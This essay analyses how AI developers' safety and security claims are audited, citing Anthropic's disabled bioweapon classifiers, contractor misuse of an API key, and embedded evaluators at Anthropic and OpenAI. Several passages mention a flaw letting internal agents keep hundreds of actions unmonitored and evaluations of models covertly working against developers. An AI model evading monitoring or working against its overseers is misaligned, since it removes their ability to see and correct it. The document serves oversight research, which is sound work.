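### Anthropic's correction of its own report

Anthropic published a Risk Report in August 2026 that revealed two faults in how it controlled who could use its models and under what safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the report at length.

The larger fault concerned classifiers, which are programs meant to block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, they didn't run on traffic through the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Flagged traffic therefore "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", and Anthropic could not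 have found the fault by reading its alerts.

The other fault was a more conventional access-control gap. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. This access route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic reported that it contained the exposure of Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took model weights or customer data.

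Anthropic published its previous Risk Report in February, while the classifiers were off. The company now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has also raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low" for chemical and biological weapons of known types, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

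This looks like ignorance of the company's own systems. More precise wording in the February report wouldn't have helped, because the report left out the platforms altogether. The outside review (METR, 2026) didn't help either, because it covered only the section on automated research, which has nothing to do with contractors' access. A reader who took that review as assurance about the whole report would have been mistaken.

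Anthropic's account of the consequences is still a self-report. The company had one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate attempts to find weaknesses (known as red-teaming), and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

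That is a sensible way to begin, but 30 clean transcripts can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that about 35 of the 378 are concerning. The red-teaming transcripts also deserve more suspicion than the others. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says in a footnote that one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, and that a red-teaming role would have served the purpose. A small team could read all 378 in a few days at most.

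Anthropic's disclosure of a fault it could have kept quiet is good evidence that the company will report some of the faults it finds, but poor evidence that it finds most of them. The disclosure may justify more trust in its reports. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the disclosures as a moderately positive sign, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." But the February report was wrong, which may justify less trust. Anthropic itself writes that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

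After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during security evaluations, members of Congress also asked about completeness. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar includes the question of whether the company could affirm that the three incidents it had found in a review of 141,006 runs were the only ones, and lists it among those Anthropic had failed to answer fully. The question is fair, but a simple "yes" would be another self-report, not independent evidence that the count is complete.

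### How much a "yes" should change an auditor's mind

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 70% chance that a provider enforces two-person approval on every system that holds weights, and the provider, when asked, says it does. If 99% of compliant providers would say yes, but so would 60% of non-compliant ones, the answer is only weak evidence of compliance.

Imagine 1,000 such providers. Of the 700 that comply, 693 say yes. Of the 300 that don't, 180 say yes. Among the 873 providers that say yes, 693 comply, which is 79%. In general, if *P* is the earlier belief, *a* the share of compliant providers that give the answer and *b* the share of non-compliant ones that do, the new belief is

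*Pa* / (*Pa* + (1 − *P*)*b*)

A test provides much stronger evidence than a provider's self-report. If 95% of compliant providers pass the test and 10% of non-compliant ones do, a pass raises the auditor's confidence that a provider is compliant from 70% to 96%.

| What the auditor learns | Compliant providers | Non-compliant providers | Belief, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider says yes | 99% | 60% | 79% |
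| Provider passes the test | 95% | 10% | 96% |
| Provider says no | 1% | 40% | 6% |
| Provider fails the test | 5% | 90% | 11% |

The percentages for providers are invented, and nobody has done the study needed to measure the 60% in particular. But the pattern depends mainly on the ratio between the two columns, not the exact figures. A "yes" that most non-compliant providers would also give is only weak evidence of compliance.

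With these numbers, a provider's admission that it has not implemented a control is even stronger evidence than a failed test, because compliant providers hardly ever make such an admission, whereas a faulty test can fail a provider that complies. Auditors can therefore accept most admissions without further checks and spend their time on claims of compliance. For the same reason, Anthropic's statement that its classifiers were off needs less checking than its statement that nobody misused the gap.

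Asking a provider the same question again adds very little evidence, because a provider that has said yes on one customer's questionnaire will normally copy that answer into the next. Someone who treated five copied answers as independent would raise their confidence from 70% to 97%, which is slightly more than the test justifies.

The auditor's starting belief also affects the result. An auditor who starts out 30% confident that the control is in place, perhaps because the provider is new and handed over its last cluster in a rush, would reach only 41% after the provider says "yes" but 80% after a passed test.

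### Remedies for unreliable reports

A remedy works if it makes non-compliant providers less likely to say yes, or helps them discover that they aren't compliant. If it cut the share of non-compliant providers that say yes from the example's 60% to 20%, a "yes" would raise the auditor's belief that a provider is compliant to 92%, close to what the test achieves.

The easiest way to make self-reports more reliable is to make their claims specific. "We use two-person approval" can be read in many ways. "As of 3 November, all four storage systems that hold weights reject a read request without a second person's approval, and two emergency accounts are exempt" leaves little room for interpretation, and an auditor can test every part of it. The date exposes outdated statements, and listing the systems makes it harder to file a score for an environment that doesn't exist. But a specific claim can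 cover only what its writer knows about, so this one would be wrong if a fifth storage system held weights and everyone had forgotten it.

Requiring a named executive to sign a self-report gives that person a reason to ask questions before it goes out, and they may want to see the test results first. The signature also makes it harder for the company to claim later that nobody was responsible. However, the executive usually depends on reports from subordinates, and may respond to the personal risk by having lawyers make the wording vaguer. A signature is therefore most useful when the form fixes the wording, so the signatory can only agree, refuse or list exceptions.

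A duty to report incidents makes it risky for a provider to stay silent about them, and a deadline limits how long a false statement can stand. Defence contractors have such a duty, and according to the 2019 audit, 126 of them reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. But for 84 incidents, the contractors couldn't determine whether private personal information was involved, and one company the auditors visited didn't document or track incidents at all, so it could hardly have reported them reliably. In its disclosure framework of September 2026, OpenAI promises to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as quoted by Reuters. That is better than waiting for certainty, but it is voluntary, and outsiders still depend on OpenAI to say what it has noticed.

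Whistleblowers have the strongest record in the contractor cases. MORSECORP's head of security began the case against it in January 2023, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team began the other case. US law gave the whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, $851,000 in the MORSECORP case and $201,250 in the Georgia Tech case. Insiders can reveal what outsiders find hardest to prove, such as that an executive knew the real score. But they can't report what they don't know, and the process is slow. The Georgia Tech suit began in July 2022, according to the settlement agreement published by the U.S. Department of Justice, and ended more than three years later.

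Those rewards come from the False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government money. An engineer who knows that a developer's public safety framework is untrue may have no case under the Act unless the company also sells to the government on terms that require the controls the framework describes. Protection from dismissal and a confidential way to reach the external assessor would still help. An assessor could ask every company for the names of security staff who left in the past year, and interview some of them.

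Of these remedies, only random checks can address all four sources of error, and only if the checker works from an independent inventory as well as the provider's claims. They are also the most expensive, since someone has to carry out the tests. The auditor should choose which claims to test after the provider signs its statement. Otherwise the provider can focus its effort on the claims it expects the auditor to choose.

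### When honesty pays

Random checks also affect the claims that nobody tests, because they change what a provider can expect from lying. Let *S* be what a provider gains from a false claim, which includes the cost of the missing control and any business that the claim wins. Let *p* be the chance that someone detects it and *F* the penalty. On average the false claim brings in *S* − *pF*, so honesty pays when

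*pF* > *S*

If a control costs $2 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to deter a provider from skipping it. At a 25% chance of detection, the penalty only has to exceed $8 million.

By this measure, the contractor settlements look small. The table uses a 10% chance of detection, which is probably too high given how few cases there have been.

| Settlement | Amount | Largest gain it would deter |
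|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | $875,000 | $87,500 |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | $460,000 |
| The two largest by April 2025 | $11 million each | $1.1 million each |

The MORSECORP whistleblower alleged that the company's false statements had won it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The profit on such contracts could easily exceed $460,000. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) says that Georgia Tech's payment was far lower than people expected from earlier cases. The payments don't include legal costs, damaged reputations or the risk of losing future contracts, any of which might worry a company more.

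For a frontier AI developer, the gain from a false claim can be much larger than the price of a security product. If putting a control in place would delay a training run and cost $50 million, and a false claim had a 10% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter it. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as well as any profits from the alleged misconduct. Whether the $2,500 penalty is large enough to matter depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, but if it counted each of a million misled consumers as a violation, each would owe $2.5 billion.

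Raising the chance of detection is often more practical than raising the penalty. Suppose a provider makes 50 claims, one of them false, and an auditor tests 10 at random. The auditor has a 20% chance of choosing the false one. If a non-compliant provider passes the test 10% of the time, as in the earlier example, the chance of detection is 18%, and the penalty has to be about 5.6 times the gain to deter the lie. If five of the 50 claims are false, the auditor has a 69% chance of choosing at least one. An isolated lie about an important control is therefore the hardest to deter by random checks alone. The auditor should always test the claims about access to weights and choose the rest at random.

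The inequality applies only to providers that know they are lying. A provider that doesn't know about its fifth storage system isn't weighing *S* against *pF*. Penalties can still encourage it to look, if the law also punishes carelessness. The False Claims Act does this by treating reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge. Without such a rule, a company could protect itself by never commissioning the kind of assessment that gave MORSECORP its score of −142.

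A company that does look for faults and finds one must decide whether to disclose it. Disclosure makes financial sense if it costs less than *pF*, the expected cost of keeping quiet. With an 18% chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, that expected cost is $1.8 million. Regulators who want companies to correct their own reports therefore have to keep the penalty for prompt disclosure well below the penalty for concealment. California's use of OpenAI's own count of incidents could discourage disclosure if other developers conclude that reporting 80 failures invites a lawsuit. But they might also notice that OpenAI was already under investigation when the state sued, and that Bonta also complains of the company's alleged lack of transparency.

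## Who audits AI developers, and with what access and duties

Random checks deter false claims only if someone can carry them out and has no reason to be lenient with the developer. Four kinds of assessor could do the work. Internal auditors are employees who check other teams and report to senior management or the board. External auditors are separate firms that the developer hires. Embedded evaluators belong to outside organisations but work inside the developer for weeks or months. Government inspectors have access by law rather than by contract.

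| Assessor | Access | Independence | Expertise | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Potentially everything, all year | Weak, because the company employs them | Know the company's own systems | Usually none |
| Paid external auditor | Whatever the contract covers | Moderate, because the firm wants to be hired again | Strong on controls and sampling, often weaker on AI hardware | The company usually decides who sees the report |
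| Embedded evaluators | From a few approved files to nearly what an employee sees | Depends on who funds them and who can end the arrangement | Strong on model behaviour | Set by agreement, often with redactions |
| Government inspectors | Whatever the law allows, by compulsion if necessary | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | Varies with the agency's budget | Set by law |

An internal auditor could notice a cable connecting the office and management networks and have it unplugged before an outside firm had signed a contract. The company has also already vetted its own auditors, so giving them deep access adds less risk than giving it to outsiders. But the company may keep its internal auditors' findings to itself, so customers can't rely on them.

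A single firm may not have all the skills an audit of AI compute requires. An accountant knows how to draw a sample from 4,000 checkpoint reads but may never have seen a baseboard controller, and a specialist in deceptive models may know nothing about badge records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) suggests combining firms, such as a Big Four accounting firm and a model evaluator. It also lists security audit firms, which would be more useful partners for an audit of compute.

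### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers. An AAL describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, including the conclusion that a company's protections are very poor, whereas RAND's security levels describe the attackers that a site should withstand.

The table applies the levels to the two-person rule for reading model weights.

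| Level | Typical audit | What the assessor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one AI system, with a few internal documents | The company says that it has the rule, and its documents don't plainly contradict this | Nobody may enforce the rule |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with internal records and interviews in several departments | The rule works on the storage systems that the assessor examined | Another system may lack it, or staff may be hiding something |
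| AAL-3, high | Several years, with authority to examine any system or decision | The rule works wherever weights are stored, and the assessor would learn of a change | Someone may have corrupted the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several separate teams | The rule holds even if the company is trying to cheat | Someone may use an evasion method that nobody has foreseen |

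An AAL-1 audit provides very little evidence about compute security. The assessor mostly queries the model from outside and learns about the company from written statements, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors at this level take the company's statements "largely at face value". A SOC 2 Type 2 report could contain better evidence about access to storage, because an accountant has at least matched some records with their approvals.

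As the paper defines AAL-2, assessors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves. They should detect basic failures of security controls, and gaps between policy and practice, in the areas they examine, but they still assume that those areas are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. An assessor who tests three storage systems without learning that a fourth exists would still meet the requirements of this level.

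AAL-3 requires direct verification of all material parts of a company's information security, and someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, unannounced inspections and destructive testing of sample chips for tampering. The inspections and chip tests cover attacks that attestation can miss.

The higher levels are still mostly aspirational. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, but said AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and funders soon invested heavily.

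The rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. A $1 million audit would be about 0.5% of the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, which was nearly $200 million. Several of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models. They know the work well, but their organisations would benefit if more developers had to commission audits.

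Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be accurate but examine the wrong system. A developer may protect its public service with careful logins and usage limits while leaving its weight storage exposed. An assessor who tests only the public service will report good security, but a thief who takes the weights can run them without any of the service's protections. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to start from the whole company, including its unreleased models and its use of computing power. If a company can't account for some of its accelerators, it may have poor records or may be hiding a training run.

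### Checking a company against its own framework

Homewood and colleagues propose a narrower exercise, a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its published safety framework. They leave adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough, to other work.

A framework can be too vague to test directly. The reviewer can use the text as it stands, judge how mature each of the company's processes is, or translate the text into a list of controls and check each one. The last option suits security best. From a promise to "restrict access to model weights", a reviewer might derive these controls:

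- the company has a complete list of the places where it stores weights
- every one of those places refuses a request from one person acting alone
- permission expires at a fixed time
- someone reviews the exceptions each month.

The translation needs the company's help, because only its engineers know how the systems work, but the reviewer should have the final say.

The sources a reviewer reads matter as much as the list of controls being checked. Homewood and colleagues sort these sources into four kinds: plans for how the company governs itself, documents on how it carries out those plans, evidence of what staff do, and technical systems such as monitoring tools and code. Their "minimalist" review uses only the first kind, has no list of controls, and ends with a public statement that a review took place. It could not detect a control that exists only on paper, and the public statement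 alone would tell a reader almost nothing. Their "comprehensive" review uses all four kinds and a full list of controls, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in the key areas.

Reviews can also expose what they are meant to protect. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend recording which files each reviewer opens, separating reviewers' duties and using supervised reading rooms. Despite this risk, reviews can be useful because employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems that they haven't reported to their own managers.

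A developer can pass a compliance review by promising little. Anthropic's 2025 framework excluded sophisticated insiders from its third security tier, so a reviewer could have found the company fully compliant without testing whether it was protected against them.

That framework was unusually specific about audits. Anthropic said it expected its future security audits to include sampling-based checks of whether its controls were operating effectively, independent validation of its threat models, and tests by experts acting as attackers. It did not promise to publish the results. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic also committed to commissioning outside compliance reviews.

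The policy that replaced it in February 2026 relies on roadmaps of planned safety work and on published Risk Reports, which outside experts review in some circumstances. A reviewer judges Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, which can expose a weak argument about security. That is a different job from sampling 59 checkpoint reads and looking for their approvals. The review can also miss a system that the report's writers forgot, such as the contractors' platforms.

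### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluation grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. The main argument for it, from Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that a test of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the developer uses the model.

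In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, desks and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

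The outside evaluators that work with Anthropic fall into three tiers, with METR at the top. In the bottom tier, Anthropic must approve what an evaluator publishes. The middle tier doesn't require that approval but gives evaluators less access than METR has. *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse*, from appdated, places Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, in the middle tier. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty evaluates models, tries to break them and tests their safeguards.

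OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers, including checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Arrangement | Main subject | Closest link to compute security |
|---|---|---|
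| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR may comment on practices, which could include security |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Model behaviour and safeguards | The safeguards limit what a model does for its users |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Whether monitoring would notice such behaviour |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | Monitoring of AI agents on internal systems |
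| OpenAI and Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Little |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Little, since the aim is to debug and align the models |

These are mainly evaluations of models. METR's planned work on monitoring comes closest to an audit of compute security, but OpenAI had agreed to it only in preliminary terms when it announced the programme. An AI agent with staff permissions is an insider, so testing whether anyone would notice its actions also tests access monitoring. A good result would not be evidence about the security of checkpoint storage, firmware controllers or the doors of a rented data centre.

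An earlier exercise at OpenAI shows that such a test can reveal a weakness that neither a policy document nor a coverage figure would. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored.

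The accounts given to embedded evaluators are also a new access path, which a security auditor should add to the inventory and test like any other. In the summer exercise, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers' company-issued devices never left the building.

### Approval of staff, limited access and money

Critics of OpenAI's programme compared it with the employee-like access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the November terms let Apollo's six evaluators work at OpenAI for four months but speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI has selected, though the evaluators can suggest others. If any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

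This restriction would seriously weaken a security audit. Managers are unlikely to list the on-call engineer who knows about an emergency account that skips the two-person rule. Employees may also say nothing if they know the company will hear of the conversation.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Even if all of this is true, the arrangement still gives assessors less access than an employee has.

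Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams, and objects that the company set different terms for each organisation. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its description of Apollo's restrictions agrees with Apollo's own account. Background checks on people who will handle unreleased models are reasonable, but a right to reject qualified evaluators without giving a reason would be harder to defend, because a company could use it to exclude those most likely to find problems.

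Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes some protections that Apollo negotiated with OpenAI. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it on the grounds that a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

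These rights make a weak result easier to recognise but do not strengthen it. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Nightingale's researchers think the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems fair given the terms.

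Anthropic's arrangement gives METR more freedom, but it is small for the task. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He compares them unfavourably with the teams of examiners who work inside large banks, an analogy Anthropic itself had used. Six people can still test a few important claims thoroughly, if they choose the claims themselves and readers don't assume the result covers the rest.

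The companies have reasons to withhold information from evaluators, who may also work with rivals and could pass trade secrets to them. Some safety details would also help malicious users. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, these concerns are why METR's team sees no model architecture by default, and why other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic can't see the team's work. They justify secure rooms and narrow redactions, but not barring an assessor from disclosing that a redaction exists. METR and Redwood could not disclose this independently after their summer exercise at OpenAI.

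Auditors can also have financial conflicts of interest. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR is funded by donations and public money. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs access to do its evaluations, and a company that dislikes its conclusions could decline to invite it back.

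Accenture and Goodfire have closer ties to AI developers. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it gains when customers trust the technology. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. He observes that Goodfire's assessment resembles contract work. This doesn't show that either firm would skew a finding, but a customer who needs an independent opinion has good reason to look elsewhere.

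Accountancy has the same difficulty when a company chooses and pays its own auditor, because a strict firm risks losing the client to a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable opinion, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want a body that inspects the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Its inspectors could repeat some of the tests from a sample of finished audits, which would expose an auditor who had signed off controls without checking them.

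OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. If all large developers paid a levy into a common fund that appointed the assessors, auditors would no longer depend on the companies they audit for their next contract. Someone would have to run the fund, though, and decide how thorough an audit it should buy.

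### What the laws require

Most of the new laws oblige developers to write and disclose things. Far fewer oblige anyone to test a security control.

| Text | Main duty | Testing or documents? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Documents |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents | Documents |
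| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | An outside check, whose depth depends on the tests the auditor performs |
| California AB 1405 | Would make AI auditors enrol with the state | Neither, since it concerns who may audit |
| EU AI Act | Protect the most capable models and their physical infrastructure; answer information requests | Tests of models; documents about security |
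| White House accord | Independent assessment of safety controls | A voluntary promise of assessment |

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it secures unreleased model weights against theft and tampering, including by insiders. The developer must follow the framework and may not make materially false statements about its implementation. This gives auditors a written standard to check against instead of a voluntary promise, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But if the chance of detection is 10%, that penalty deters only lies worth less than $100,000 to the company. The law does not require outside audits, which would raise the chance of detection.

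The duty to report incidents leaves a gap for a security auditor. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, so a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone may not meet that part of the definition. Brundage and colleagues class information security as fully within the scope of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. That accurately describes the subjects the laws address, but it doesn't mean that anyone has to check a storage system.

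Illinois goes furthest by requiring an independent audit every year. A yearly audit could still consist largely of reading policies and interviewing managers, so it will be worth checking in the first reports how the auditors chose their samples and what they tried to break. A regulator could ask each auditor to list the systems it tested, with the number of items checked and the deviations found. This would take little effort and would make it easy to recognise an audit that was mostly a document review.

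The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for the most capable ones, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and, unusually, for its physical infrastructure. The same article requires them to evaluate and adversarially test the model, but it does not require equivalent testing of the data centre. The European Commission can demand documents and information, fine providers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use these powers to obtain a security plan or a list of storage systems, but they are a poor substitute for testing the controls directly, for example by trying to read a checkpoint without approval.

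The White House accord, which the chiefs of six technology companies signed in September 2026, has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its "safety controls", and it says that its four embedded assessments support its commitments. If model evaluations can satisfy the commitment to independent assessments, a company could honour it without letting anyone test who can reach the weights. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI has separately committed to third-party audits of its security controls. An outsider would learn much more about OpenAI's compute from the scope and results of those audits.

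### Who confirms the repair

Other industries show how much security rules depend on verification. Among the seven American security regimes that RAND's Mitch and colleagues compared, nuclear power has some of the strongest verification. Federal inspectors stage mock attacks on each power plant at least once every three years to see whether the guards stop an intruder. In health care, federal investigators respond mostly to complaints and reported breaches, so a missing control can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

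Enforcement can also end when its legal authority expires. Congress let the authority for the federal chemical plant security programme lapse in July 2023, and inspectors could no longer require plants to comply. The plants kept their fences and cameras, but outsiders no longer had assurance that the owners would maintain them. Voluntary access to an AI developer is even easier to lose, because the company can end it unilaterally.

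A regulator that can suspend a licence can use that power to insist on repairs, but an embedded evaluator can usually only publish its findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay is normal in security research because publicly describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It also means that readers may first learn of a flaw when the company says it has been fixed.

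After the summer exercise, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations said they had not verified the fixes, so although the vulnerabilities were found independently, the claim that they were patched comes only from OpenAI.

The assessor who found a fault is usually best placed to confirm the repair, because they know how to repeat the test. In the example of the backup system that ignored the two-person rule, the assessor would try again to restore the dummy checkpoint alone. If the system refuses, the company has closed that route. The assessor should then find out why the system was exempt and look for other systems exempt for the same reason, perhaps by checking every storage system that the same team installed. A return visit some months later would show whether an engineer has restored the exemption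 during an outage.

Retesting only some of the repairs is risky when there are few of them. If a company reports that it has fixed 20 faults but 4 remain, an assessor who retests 5 at random has a 28% chance of missing all 4. Retesting all 20 takes much less work than the original audit, because the tests already exist. If the assessor can't return, another outsider can repeat the tests from the written record. The report should mark each repair as "claimed by the company" until a retest confirms it, and only then as "confirmed".

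The agreement must also specify what happens if a control fails the retest. Homewood and colleagues discuss delaying certain development or deployment steps until the company complies. For a training cluster, the developer could agree before the audit that no new training run will use the backup system until an outsider has tried and failed to read a checkpoint from that system alone.
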